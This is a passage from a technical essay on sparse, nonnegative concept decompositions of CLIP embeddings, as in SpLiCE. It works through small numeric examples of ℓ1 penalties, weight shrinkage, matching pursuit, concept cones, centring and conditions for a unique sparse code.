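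The tiger example is also less conclusive than it seems. People easily understand "no tiger", so a negated concept can be meaningful without having an opposite. But it is hard to know whether a negative weight on "tiger" means "no tiger". A picture of a kitchen contains no tiger, but it also contains no submarine and none of several thousand other things in the vocabulary. People usually mention an absence because someone might have expected the thing to be there. An optimization procedure subtracts "tiger" if that improves the fit, regardless of whether anyone would expect a tiger. This can happen, for example, when a positive weight on "stripes" has moved the sum too far toward tigers.

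The semantic argument against negative weights is best understood as a claim that they are ambiguous. A negative weight might mean that a concept is absent, that its opposite is present, or that the weight is correcting for another atom, and the reader can't tell which from the number alone.

### Antonyms and "not" in CLIP

Even when a word has an opposite, a negative weight on the word may not point to that opposite. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with 71 antonym pairs from MIT States, an image dataset of objects in different states. They embedded both words of each pair with CLIP and computed their cosine similarity. They also put "not" in front of every word in their vocabulary and compared each word with its negated form.

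| Average cosine similarity | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Word and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Word and "not" plus the word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

If antonyms were opposite vectors, their similarity would be −1. The values before centring are hard to interpret because even unrelated texts tend to have a positive similarity. After centring, the average similarity between texts is about zero, so the antonyms' average of 0.14 means they are slightly more alike than unrelated texts, perhaps because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" describe the same kinds of things. The standard deviation was 0.22, so some pairs probably had a negative similarity, but −1 is more than five standard deviations below the antonyms' average.

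This is good evidence against reading a negative weight as the antonym. Suppose "hot" and "cold" have the average similarity of 0.14. The reverse of the "hot" vector then has a similarity of −0.14 with "cold", so subtracting "hot" moves the sum slightly away from "cold" as well. Reading "hot −0.05" as "a little cold" would therefore get the direction wrong. SpLiCE avoids the problem by including antonyms in the vocabulary, so that "cold" can have a positive weight.

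The result does not show that negative weights are uninterpretable, since the direction opposite to "tiger" might still correspond to something people can recognise. One could test this by collecting the images whose embeddings have the most negative similarity with "tiger" and asking people what the images have in common.

Embedding the phrase "not tiger" is a different test from reversing the "tiger" vector, because the phrase has its own text embedding, which need not point the opposite way. The similarity of 0.61 suggests that "not" has only a weak effect on CLIP's text embeddings. Adding negated phrases to the vocabulary therefore cannot express absences, because an atom for "not tiger" would point largely in the same direction as "tiger" and would tend to match pictures of tigers.

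### Parts that can only add up

The algebraic argument comes from nonnegative matrix factorization, a method that Lee and Seung presented in 1999. They arranged 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, as the columns of a matrix V and approximated it by a product,

V ≈ WH.

Each column of W is a basis image, which serves as an atom, and each column of H is the code of one face. No entry of W or H may be negative. The method used for comparison, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the data vary most and allows both positive and negative entries. Each method produced 49 basis images.

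Principal component analysis produced basis images that cover the whole face, some of which look like distorted faces. It reproduces a photograph by adding some basis images and subtracting others, so one can put a mouth in the wrong place as long as another removes it. A single basis image therefore need not look like anything in the photograph. When the basis images and their weights are nonnegative, no image can subtract what another adds. If basis image a adds WᵢₐHₐ to pixel i, the finished pixel is at least that bright. No other image can correct a misplaced feature, and nonnegative matrix factorisation learned localised features instead, such as several versions of mouths and noses.

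Lee and Seung applied the same method to word counts in encyclopedia articles. It represented an article on the US Constitution by adding a group of words containing "supreme" and "court" to another containing "president" and "congress". They judged the results by inspection, without asking other people to rate them. They cautioned that the method might not find parts in harder cases, such as objects seen from very different viewpoints.

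Cancellation affects concept atoms in a similar way. In an invented example with two dimensions, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "kitten" (0.8, 0.6), and let the image embedding be (0, 1), which is at a right angle to "cat". A signed code can reproduce it exactly, up to rounding:

1.67 × (0.8, 0.6) − 1.33 × (1, 0) = (0, 1).

"Kitten" has the largest weight, yet the sum has no component in the direction of "cat". A signed sum can still be meaningful, and a careful reader might work out that "kitten" minus "cat" leaves something like youth. But that meaning comes from the difference between the two entries, and someone who reads them one by one would think of cats.

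The best nonnegative code for the same embedding is "kitten" alone, at 0.6. The reconstruction is (0.48, 0.36), which does contain some "cat" but has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the embedding. Nonnegativity has made the code describe the reconstruction accurately, but the reconstruction is worse. Adding "young" to the vocabulary might allow both an accurate description and a good reconstruction, which is one reason SpLiCE uses such a large vocabulary.

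The argument carries over to SpLiCE only in part. Lee and Seung constrained both the atoms and the weights, which suits pixels and word counts because neither can be negative. SpLiCE constrains only the weights, and so do Murphy and colleagues. When the atoms have entries of both signs, two positive weights can still partly cancel. Let "beach" be (0.8, 0.6) and "office" (−0.8, 0.6). Then

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.72).

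This vector has a cosine similarity of −0.08 with "office", so it points slightly away from that concept, yet the code gives "office" a positive weight. Such mismatches are probably mild in a code with few atoms, but nonnegative weights do not rule them out.

Lee and Seung's method learns its atoms, so nonnegativity can shape them into parts. SpLiCE loses this benefit because its vocabulary is fixed, and nonnegativity affects only which words it selects and how much of each it adds. Lee and Seung's pictures of noses and mouths are therefore weak evidence for nonnegative weights on a fixed vocabulary.

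### The comparison with human captions

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SpLiCE with a version that allows negative weights. They report that this version reconstructed CIFAR100 embeddings slightly better, but that its concepts agreed less well with human-written captions for MSCOCO photographs. They describe nonnegativity as essential to performance, but of these two results, only the caption result supports that description.

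Allowing negative weights improved SpLiCE's reconstruction only marginally. Some improvement was unsurprising, because every nonnegative code is also an allowed signed code, so the best signed code with a given number of atoms fits at least as well as the best nonnegative one. The small difference suggests that subtracting a word is seldom necessary, perhaps because the 15,000-word vocabulary usually contains another word that can be added instead.

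To measure agreement with captions, Bhalla and colleagues split each caption into words, dropped common ones such as "the", and embedded the rest with CLIP. They then computed the Hausdorff distance between the caption words and all atoms with nonzero weights. This involves finding the nearest caption word for each atom and the nearest atom for each caption word, and taking the largest of all these distances. For a set A of atoms and a set B of caption words, with d(a, b) the distance between two embeddings, it is

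max { maxₐ min_b d(a, b), max_b minₐ d(a, b) }.

This formula does not use the signs of the weights. Take a photograph with the caption "a dog on a beach" and a code that gives "dog" 0.10, "beach" 0.08 and "snow" −0.03. The weight on "snow" is correct if it means that there is no snow, but the measure treats it the same as a positive weight. Because the formula takes the largest distance, this one atom can determine the whole score. If a signed code also has more atoms, it has more chances to include one that is far from every caption word.

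Bhalla and colleagues explain the lower agreement similarly. They write that negative concepts often correspond to things that are not in the image, which captions are unlikely to mention. But this explanation undermines the result as an argument for nonnegativity, because comparing concepts with captions penalizes negative weights whether or not they would help a reader.

The result also doesn't show that the negative weights were informative, because almost any word drawn at random from the vocabulary would name something missing from a given photograph. One would need to know whether the subtracted words named things whose absence a person would think worth mentioning, such as a diner when a chair at the dinner table is empty.

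A fairer comparison would score only the positive atoms of the signed code against the captions and ask people to judge the negative atoms separately. If the positive atoms did as well as SpLiCE's, the case against signed codes would rest on the negative atoms alone. If they did worse, that would be better evidence for the algebraic argument, because it would suggest that subtraction lets unsuitable words into the positive part, as with "kitten" above.

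### Describing an image and deciding its class

The absence of a feature matters more for deciding what something is than for describing it. A description of a brown horse can leave out that the horse has no stripes, but the missing stripes are strong evidence for someone deciding whether the animal is a zebra. An argument that negative concepts are unhelpful in descriptions may therefore not apply to classification.

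The remark by Zhou and colleagues concerns decisions, since they decompose the vector that a classifier uses to recognise a class. Let a be the list of activations that the image produces, q₁, q₂, … the concept vectors and s₁, s₂, … their coefficients. The score of the class is then

s₁(q₁·a) + s₂(q₂·a) + … + r·a + b,

where r is the part of the class vector that the concepts leave unexplained and b is a constant. Positive coefficients do not make every term positive. If an image without a hedge makes q₁·a negative for "hedge", the missing hedge lowers the score for "topiary garden". Absence can count against a class even though all the coefficients are positive.

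The constraint prevents the presence of a concept from counting as evidence against a class. The scene explanations in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues included such evidence, with a wall counting against "golf course". Under the rule used by Zhou and colleagues, this kind of effect can only end up in the residual r. They report an average unexplained share of 65.9 percent for one scene classifier and attribute it to the limits of their dictionary and to visual features for which people have no concept. The ban on negative coefficients may also contribute.

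SpLiCE places the constraint on the description of the image, which leaves the decision free to use both signs. A classifier can take the weights in the code and multiply each by a coefficient of its own. An invented rule for recognising zebras might be

score = −1 + 30 × (weight of "stripes") − 20 × (weight of "saddle").

A picture with a weight of 0.05 on "stripes" and none on "saddle" scores 0.5. Without the stripes, the score falls to −1. A weight of 0.04 on "saddle" would lower either score by 0.8. The rule therefore uses both the absence of an expected concept and the presence of a contrary one, although no weight in the code is negative.

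Bhalla and colleagues train classifiers of this kind on SpLiCE codes and mention no restriction on the sign of the coefficients. They test one on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which land birds mostly appear against land backgrounds. The classifier recognised only 48 percent of water birds on land. Setting the weights of "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and two-word phrases with "forest" to zero raised this to 60 percent. The classifier had evidently used negative weights to treat the forest recorded in the codes as evidence against a water bird.

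Murphy and colleagues likewise combine nonnegative word codes with a model whose coefficients can be positive or negative. They predict brain activity from the codes by linear regression, with a penalty that limits the size of the coefficients but not their sign. Both cases show that a later stage can use negative evidence even when the descriptions are nonnegative, but neither shows that people understand a negative coefficient easily.

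This division of labour works less well when the reader of the description has to make the decision. A doctor's report on an X-ray may state that there is no fracture, because the person deciding on treatment needs to know that someone looked for one. A zero weight on "fracture" would not show this, since the sparsity penalty could also have removed a faint sign of a break.

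## How the two constraints select one decomposition

Requiring few concepts and no negative weights rules out most of the codes that fit an embedding, but several can remain. A method then needs a rule for choosing among them, and this rule affects which words the reader sees.

A small example can show how the choice works. It uses the words of the earlier two-dimensional example, with "park" in a new position. Let "dog" be (1, 0), "grass" (0, 1) and "park" (0.8, 0.6), and let the embedding be z = (0.6, 0.8). For every number t, the weights

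dog = 0.6 − 0.8t, grass = 0.8 − 0.6t, park = t

reproduce z exactly. Three of these codes use only two atoms.

| Code | Nonzero weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 dog + 0.8 grass | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.35 grass + 0.75 park | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1.33 park − 0.47 dog | 2 | 1.8 |

Nonnegativity limits t to the range from 0 to 0.75, which removes the third code. The other two codes lie at the ends of this range, and every code between them uses all three atoms. "Dog and grass" and "grass and park" therefore tie for the fewest atoms.

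### From counting atoms to adding weights

Bhalla and colleagues start from an ideal problem. They look for the nonnegative code with the fewest nonzero weights whose reconstruction is close enough to z in direction:

min ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, and ε is a small tolerance. In the example, "park" alone has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with z, so it is the answer if the required similarity is 0.95. If the required similarity is 0.99, no single atom meets it, and there is a tie again.

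A realistic vocabulary is too large to solve this problem by trying every combination. A vocabulary of 15,000 atoms contains about 1.6 × 10³⁵ sets of ten. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) notes that finding the sparsest vector that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

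Bhalla and colleagues therefore solve a different problem:

min ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ subject to w ≥ 0.

The first term is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the embedding. The second penalizes the sum of the weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

The penalty produces exact zeros because it rises in proportion to a weight, even when the weight is tiny. Let r = z − Cw be the part of the embedding that the code has not yet explained. Raising the weight of an atom c by a tiny amount δ lowers the squared error by about 2δ(c·r) and raises the penalty by 2λδ. This reduces the sum of the two only if c·r is greater than λ, and otherwise an unused atom stays at zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights would not produce these zeros, because it barely rises when a weight first moves away from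 zero, so every atom with a positive c·r would get a little weight.

The sum also breaks the tie in the example, since 1.1 is less than 1.4. No nonnegative code for z has a smaller sum. The vector y = (0.5, 1) has an inner product of 1 with "grass", 1 with "park" and 0.5 with "dog". If a nonnegative code reproduces z, then z·y, which is 1.1, equals the "grass" weight plus the "park" weight plus half the "dog" weight. The sum of all three weights is therefore 1.1 plus half the "dog" weight, so it is at least 1.1 and equals 1.1 only if the "dog" weight is zero. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) uses linear programming to characterise, for any system of equations, when only one nonnegative solution has the smallest sum.

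The decomposition with the smallest sum of weights does not always use the fewest atoms. Suppose the embedding is (0, 0, 1). Two atoms, (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0, 0.6), reproduce it with weights of 0.83 each, for a sum of 1.67. Three other atoms each have a third entry of 0.8, and their first two entries point in evenly spaced directions. They reproduce the embedding with weights of 0.42 each, for a sum of 1.25. The penalty selects the three atoms because each is closer to the embedding. The sum of weights is thus a substitute for the number of atoms, and minimising it favours words that resemble the whole image over words that each describe a part of it.

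Bhalla and colleagues first write an objective that subtracts the penalty from the cosine similarity, then replace the cosine with squared distance because the first version is not convex. The first version also has a scaling problem: halving all the weights halves the penalty but leaves the cosine unchanged, so one could make the penalty arbitrarily small without removing any atoms. Squared distance prevents this because it counts a reconstruction that is too short as an error.

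### Why the weights shrink

The penalty affects the size of the weights as well as the choice of atoms. For a single atom c of length one, the quantity to minimise is

w² − 2w(c·z) + 1 + 2λw,

and its minimum is at w = c·z − λ, or at zero if that number is negative. The best weight for "park" alone is 0.96 without a penalty. At λ = 0.6 it is 0.36, although the direction of the reconstruction is the same.

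| λ | Dog | Grass | Park | Cosine similarity with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Adjusting one weight at a time while holding the others fixed gives the code for λ = 0.2. "Park" starts at 0.96 − 0.2 = 0.76. "Grass" then gets 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.76 − 0.2 = 0.144, because "park" already supplies some of what "grass" would. Updating "park" again lowers it to 0.674, which raises "grass" to 0.196, and the two weights converge to 0.625 and 0.225. "Dog" stays at zero throughout. This code has a squared error of 0.05 but a lower penalty than the exact code with the same two atoms, so the sum of error and penalty is 0.39 rather than 0.44.

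SpLiCE's weights show the same shrinkage. The six weights in the zebra example add up to 0.25, so the reconstruction has a length of at most 0.25, compared with 1 for the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues note that their reconstructions are short and rescale them to length 1. Rescaling doesn't correct the proportions between weights, because it multiplies them all by the same number. In the "grass" and "park" example, "grass" has 47 percent of the weight of "park" in the exact code but only 36 percent at λ = 0.2. One remedy would be to keep the selected atoms and recompute their weights without the penalty, which in this example gives 0.35 and 0.75 again.

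λ works as a price, and the number of atoms depends on how many are worth that price for a given image. Bhalla and colleagues report that values of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 atoms on most of their datasets. In the two-dimensional example, two atoms remain until λ reaches 0.56, then one until 0.96. Someone who wants exactly ten atoms for every image would have to adjust λ for each one.

For large collections, Bhalla and colleagues use the ADMM algorithm, which keeps two copies of each code. In each round, it updates one copy to reduce the squared error. It updates the other by subtracting a fixed amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. A third list of numbers records how far the copies differ, and the algorithm uses it to bring them together. With batches of 1,024 embeddings, the copies agreed closely in fewer than 1,000 rounds.

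In the example, "dog" gets no weight at any value of λ, even though its cosine similarity with the embedding is 0.6, because "park" points partly in the same direction. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in SpLiCE, whose codes consist mostly of nouns. They suggest that nouns take the place of adjectives and verbs because they can express the same content in fewer words, as "lemon" expresses both "yellow" and "fruit". This keeps the description short, but a search of the codes for "yellow" would miss lemons.

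### Choosing atoms one at a time

Matching pursuit produces a sparse code without a penalty. At each step, it finds the atom whose inner product with the unexplained part r is largest in absolute value, adds the signed inner product to that atom's coefficient in the code, and subtracts the same multiple of the atom from r.

In the example, the inner products with z are 0.6 for "dog", 0.8 for "grass" and 0.96 for "park", so the method takes 0.96 of "park". This leaves r = (−0.168, 0.224). It next takes 0.224 of "grass", which leaves (−0.168, 0), and finally −0.168 of "dog". The code

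0.96 park + 0.224 grass − 0.168 dog

is exact, but it uses all three atoms and one weight is negative. The method took too much "park" in the first step and had to correct for it later. If one forbids negative steps, it stops after "grass" with a cosine similarity of 0.993.

Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids the overshoot by recomputing the weights of all selected atoms after each step. In the example, it reaches 0.35 grass + 0.75 park in two steps. According to Bhalla and colleagues, an earlier concept method for CLIP by Chattopadhyay and colleagues uses this algorithm and includes negative concepts. Zhou and colleagues explained class vectors with a method that is also greedy but keeps all weights positive.

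A greedy method doesn't shrink the weights, and it gives direct control over the number of atoms, since one can stop after ten. But it never removes an atom it has selected. For an embedding that is an equal mixture of "dog" and "grass", it would still select "park" first and then keep it. *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems* points out that matching pursuit with many iterations produces codes that are only approximately sparse, with many tiny weights, whereas one standard way of minimising the ℓ1 sum gives exact zeros.

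### What nonnegative sums can reach

The embedding in the example lies between "dog" and "grass", so positive weights can reproduce it. They cannot reproduce the embedding (0.6, −0.8), which a signed code can write as 0.6 dog − 0.8 grass. The best nonnegative code is 0.6 dog, with a cosine similarity of only 0.6, because "grass" and "park" both point upwards and adding either would make the match worse.

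The vectors that nonnegative weights can produce form a cone, here the quarter of the plane between "dog" and "grass". "Park" lies inside the cone, so including it allows shorter codes but doesn't enlarge the set of vectors they can produce. Adding an atom "indoors" at (0, −1) widens the cone to half the plane, and 0.6 dog + 0.8 indoors reproduces the new embedding exactly.

Bhalla and colleagues include antonyms in their vocabulary for this reason. Real antonyms are less useful than "indoors" is in the example, because CLIP does not place them in opposite directions. Adding "cold" therefore widens the cone but cannot replace the reverse of the "hot" vector.

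Rocchi and colleagues use cones to compare sparse autoencoders, which learn concept directions from data, with concept bottleneck models, which learn them from human labels and classify images from the scores of named concepts. Both have nonnegative codes, so each dictionary D of directions d₁, d₂, … defines a concept cone, the set of all sums α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … with no negative α. A concept direction from one method is recoverable from the other's dictionary exactly when it lies in that dictionary's cone. For example, a dictionary with only "dog" and "grass" can recover "park" as 0.8 dog + 0.6 grass, but it cannot recover "indoors".

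Sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that vary greatly between training runs, so one proposed check is whether a few learned atoms, added with positive weights, can reproduce concepts that people have labelled. If they can, the dictionary is more plausible. The check must limit the number of atoms because a large dictionary's cone can contain every direction, including meaningless ones. The comparison also treats sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models as more alike than they are. A concept bottleneck model scores its concepts and passes the scores to a classifier, but never adds the concept vectors up to rebuild the embedding, so its cone describes only what one could build from its directions.

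### Centring and the modality gap

Without centring, most images would lie outside the cone of the words. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.3 among captions. For vectors of length one, this means that their mean has a length of about √0.3, or 0.55, so a typical caption has a component of about 0.55 in a direction that all captions share. Images also share a direction, which is roughly at right angles to that of the captions because the similarities between images and captions average about zero.

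If single words behave like captions, every positive weight adds more of the shared text component, which the image lacks, and no other positive weight can be relied on to remove it. A signed code could cancel this component by subtracting one word from another, but a nonnegative code can only limit it by keeping all its weights small. With an average image-text similarity near zero, few words would even have an inner product with the image above λ. Bhalla and colleagues write that the gap between image and text embeddings prevents nonnegative decomposition, and SpLiCE did worse on all three of their measures without the alignment step.

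Subtracting the two averages removes the shared components, and it also changes the cone. Let gᵢ be the original word embeddings and m their average. The differences gᵢ − m add up to zero, so the negative of any one of them equals the sum of all the others. Once SpLiCE has centred its vocabulary, positive weights on the other 14,999 words can therefore produce the negative of the centred "tiger" vector. If the centred words span the space, their cone is the whole space, and a nonnegative code can reproduce any embedding.

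Nonnegativity by itself thus no longer limits what SpLiCE can represent. It has an effect only together with sparsity, because expressing the direction opposite to a word's may take hundreds of other words. A code with ten atoms can't include that many, so in practice it leaves the embedding's components in such directions unexplained.

Centring gives image and text embeddings the same average, zero, but they can still differ in other ways. For example, the direction that photographs of dogs have in common could differ from the direction of the word "dog".

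Centring also makes weights relative to the collection's average, so a weight of 0.05 on "dog" means more of "dog" than is average for that collection. Suppose the atoms stay the same, but the picture at (0.6, 0.8) comes from a collection of dog-show photographs whose average is (0.6, 0.2). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0.6), and the code contains only "grass", because the picture has no more of "dog" than the average photograph in the collection. Bhalla and colleagues avoid such shifts by using the average of the MSCOCO photographs in all their experiments, so their codes are comparable across datasets.

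### When a sparse code is unique

If two different codes with k atoms each reproduce the same embedding exactly, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) states that a code with fewer nonzero weights than half the spark is the unique sparsest solution. In the example, any two atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. The guarantee therefore covers only codes with a single atom, which is consistent with the tie between the two codes that use two atoms.

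The spark of a large dictionary is hard to compute, but the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, gives a lower limit. Suppose that s atoms with weights vᵢ add up to zero, and let vⱼ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with atom j shows that

|vⱼ| ≤ (s − 1) μ |vⱼ|,

so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code with k atoms is therefore the unique sparsest one if

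k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

SpLiCE allows a similarity of up to 0.9 between two entries in its vocabulary. At μ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.06, so the guarantee covers only codes with one atom. μ would have to be below 1/3 to cover codes with two atoms, and below 1/19 to cover codes with ten.

Centring changes μ, so the cutoff of 0.9 may not describe the dictionary that SpLiCE uses. If every word has about the same inner product q with the average word, and the squared length of the average is also q, then centring turns a cosine similarity s into (s − q)/(1 − q). The drop from 0.72 to 0.14 for antonyms implies that q is about 0.67, and the drop from 0.87 to 0.61 for words and their negated forms implies 0.65. With these values, centring lowers a similarity of 0.9 to about 0.7, but the guarantee still covers only one atom. Centring can also raise μ. In the example, μ rises from 0.8 to 0.96 because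 centring leaves "dog" and "grass" pointing in almost opposite directions.

No other vocabulary of this size would allow many more atoms. Even with 15,000 atoms spread as evenly as possible in 512 dimensions, some pair would have an absolute similarity of at least 0.043, and the condition would cover decompositions of at most 12 atoms. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) cites better limits for dictionaries composed of sets of perpendicular atoms, such as k < 1/μ for two such sets, but words don't have this structure.

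The condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. If every set of 512 SpLiCE atoms were linearly independent, the spark would be 513, and every exact code with up to 256 atoms would be the unique sparsest one. The main difficulty is that SpLiCE's codes are approximate. If two words have a cosine similarity of 0.9, replacing a weight of 0.05 on one with a weight of 0.045 on the other changes the reconstruction by only about 0.02, which is small next to the error SpLiCE already accepts. Two different codes can therefore be about equally good.

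The optimisation problem still returns one answer, but tiny differences may decide which. Suppose that "sofa" and "couch" have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other, and consider only these two atoms. If "sofa" has an inner product of 0.30 with the image and λ is 0.25, then "couch" gets a positive weight only if its own inner product is above

0.25 + 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.295.

At 0.294, "couch" gets zero and "sofa" gets 0.05. In the next photograph, the weights may be reversed. A count of how often "sofa" appears in a collection would then partly reflect the choice between synonyms. Adding the weights of related words would be safer. Bhalla and colleagues did this when they combined "swimwear", "bra", "trunks" and "underwear" to compare the classes "woman" and "man".

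### Atoms that are active together

Coherence depends on the most similar pair in the dictionary, even if the two atoms never occur in the same code. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap between atoms matters only to the extent that codes use them together. For atoms dᵢ and dⱼ of length one, they define effective interference as

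Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × (how often both are active) × (the average product of their weights when they are).

The squared length of the reconstruction equals the sum of the squared weights plus a cross-term for each pair of atoms. For 0.35 grass + 0.75 park, the squares add up to 0.685 and the cross-term is 2 × 0.35 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.315, so almost a third of the squared length belongs to neither atom alone. For 0.6 dog + 0.8 grass, the cross-term is zero. For 1.33 park − 0.47 dog, the squares add up to about 2 and the cross-term is about −1, which is the kind of cancellation that nonnegative weights are meant to prevent.

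Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. During training, the squared effective interference fell from its peak, but overlap across the whole dictionary increased, so the atoms were not becoming perpendicular in general. In the most restricted versions, the atoms that moved apart were mainly those that were often active together.

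These versions compute each weight from the inner product of the embedding with the atom itself, which is accurate only if the active atoms are perpendicular. In the two-dimensional example, the inner products would be 0.6, 0.8 and 0.96, and using all three as weights would count the same content several times. Versions that use separate vectors to compute the weights and to rebuild the embedding can keep overlapping atoms. In those versions, positive and negative cross-terms together amounted to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's squared length.

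Their results suggest that a high μ may do less harm than the uniqueness condition implies. "Sofa" and "couch" do not interfere if a code rarely contains both, and the penalty usually keeps only one of them. Low interference does not make the choice between them more stable, though, because it does not account for atoms the code could have used instead. Costa and Tolooshams also warn that interference does not measure whether a reconstruction is accurate or whether people can understand its atoms.

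### Uniqueness from nonnegativity alone

For some dictionaries, requiring nonnegative weights leaves only one code, even without a sparsity penalty. Suppose the embedding in the example is exactly "dog", or (1, 0). If weights can be negative, infinitely many codes produce this embedding, since dog = 1 − 0.8t, grass = −0.6t and park = t works for every t. But a positive t makes the "grass" weight negative and a negative t makes the "park" weight negative, so the only nonnegative code is "dog" with weight 1.

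*A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein, 2008) proves that a sufficiently sparse nonnegative solution is the only nonnegative solution, provided that some vector has a positive inner product with every atom. How sparse the solution must be depends on a form of coherence. *Sparse non-negative solution of a linear system of equations is unique* (2008), by the same researchers, treats the case where the atoms and data are both nonnegative, and shows that a variant of matching pursuit is guaranteed to find the sparse solution. This case fits pixels and word counts better than CLIP embeddings, which have both positive and negative entries.

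SpLiCE's vocabulary does not meet the condition on y. After centring, some positive multiples of the atoms add up to zero, so the atoms' inner products with any vector y, weighted by the same multipliers, also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. These multipliers form a nonnegative code for the zero vector, and adding any amount of it to another code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. An exact nonnegative code for a centred vocabulary is therefore never unique. Centring widens the cone enough to include the images, but nonnegativity alone no longer selects one code. In SpLiCE, the ℓ1 penalty has to do this, since every such addition increases the sum of the weights.

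The same trade-off affects results on approximate codes. *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) shows that nonnegativity can be about as effective as an explicit penalty if the matrix has certain additional properties. Researchers would then not have to choose λ. This can happen if all atoms point in roughly the same direction. If every pair has a cosine similarity of at least s, the squared length of the reconstruction is at least s times the squared sum of the weights. Large weights therefore make the reconstruction too long, so the squared error already penalizes them. Uncentred word embeddings are closer to this situation than centred ones, for which positively weighted atoms can cancel.

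### How nonnegativity produces zeros

Nonnegativity sets some weights to zero even where it does not make the code unique, because an atom whose best weight would be negative gets a weight of zero instead. For the embedding (0.6, −0.8) and the original three atoms, the best nonnegative code at λ = 0 has only one nonzero weight. But nonnegativity alone usually leaves a code too long to read. With SpLiCE's centred vocabulary and no penalty, an exact nonnegative code could need as many as 512 atoms.

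Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect in a trained model instead of an optimised code. Their model adds one layer to CLIP's image encoder and another to its text encoder. Each layer turns an embedding into a list of concept scores. To match an image with a text, the model scales both lists to length one, multiplies their scores concept by concept, and adds up the largest products. The standard version uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. Shi and colleagues remove negative scores because they are ambiguous and because they can make a shared absence count as a resemblance. For example, if an image and a text both score −0.5 on "snow", the product is +0.25, which increases the match.

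They compared ReLU with three alternatives and reported the average sum of absolute scores, where a lower value means a sparser list.

| Treatment of the scores | Image scores, ℓ1 | Text scores, ℓ1 | Average best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 60.7 | 0.002 |
| Squaring | 58.8 | 23.5 | 0.044 |
| Sigmoid | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.079 |
| ReLU | 2.7 | 5.7 | 0.271 |

If a list of scores has Euclidean length one, an ℓ1 sum of L requires at least L² nonzero entries. The untreated image scores must therefore involve nearly 4,000 concepts on average, while the sum after ReLU is compatible with as few as eight. The difference arises because ReLU turns a whole range of scores into exact zeros. Removing negative values is not enough, as the other two rows show. Squaring and the sigmoid function, which maps every score to a number between 0 and 1, also remove them, yet the lists remain much denser.

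The same density probably explains the low match of 0.002 without ReLU. If both lists spread their weight evenly over about 4,000 concepts, each product is about 1/4,000. In its main ImageNet setting, the model adds up the five largest products, which would come to about 0.001. Shi and colleagues interpret the higher match with ReLU as greater confidence in the prediction, but confidence would also depend on how well the image matches the wrong classes, which the table does not show.

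The training labels also contributed to the sparsity. If ReLU had removed a random half of equally large scores, the ℓ1 sum would have fallen from 63 to about 45. It fell much further, so most of the remaining weight must lie on a few concepts. Shi and colleagues trained the image layer with labels from an object detector, which they used to check only for concepts related to the image's class. They labeled all other concepts absent, which pushes those concepts' scores below zero, where ReLU removes them. When people reviewed a sample of high-scoring concepts that the detector had not checked, they judged 72.9 percent to be visible in the image. Some of the model's zeros may therefore correspond to concepts that are present in the image, and Shi and colleagues recommend treating unchecked concepts as unknown during training.

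## Concepts that a single nonnegative weight represents poorly

A nonnegative weight suits a concept such as "zebra", which can be missing from a picture or present to some degree. It suits other concepts less well. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, a colour has a hue as well as a strength, and every retriever is also a dog and an animal. Researchers have proposed a different change to the constraints for each case.

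### Activation functions as sparsity penalties

The objection about positive and negative poles comes from work on sparse autoencoders for language models. For every atom, such an autoencoder computes a score, which is the inner product of the embedding with a learned vector, plus a constant. An activation function then turns the scores into weights, most of them zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that three common activation functions each solve a small optimisation problem. If u is the list of scores, they return the nonnegative weights w that minimise

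½‖w − u‖² + λR(w),

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes.

This formula comes from the kind of problem that SpLiCE solves. If every weight starts at zero, one step to reduce the squared reconstruction error gives the inner products between the embedding and the atoms, and applying the penalty to these gives the formula. SpLiCE continues until the weights settle, whereas a sparse autoencoder stops after one step. In the earlier example with z = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.2, one step gives "dog" 0.4, "grass" 0.6 and "park" 0.76, although the best code contains no "dog". Sparse autoencoders can partly make up for this because they learn the vectors used to compute the scores separately from the atoms.

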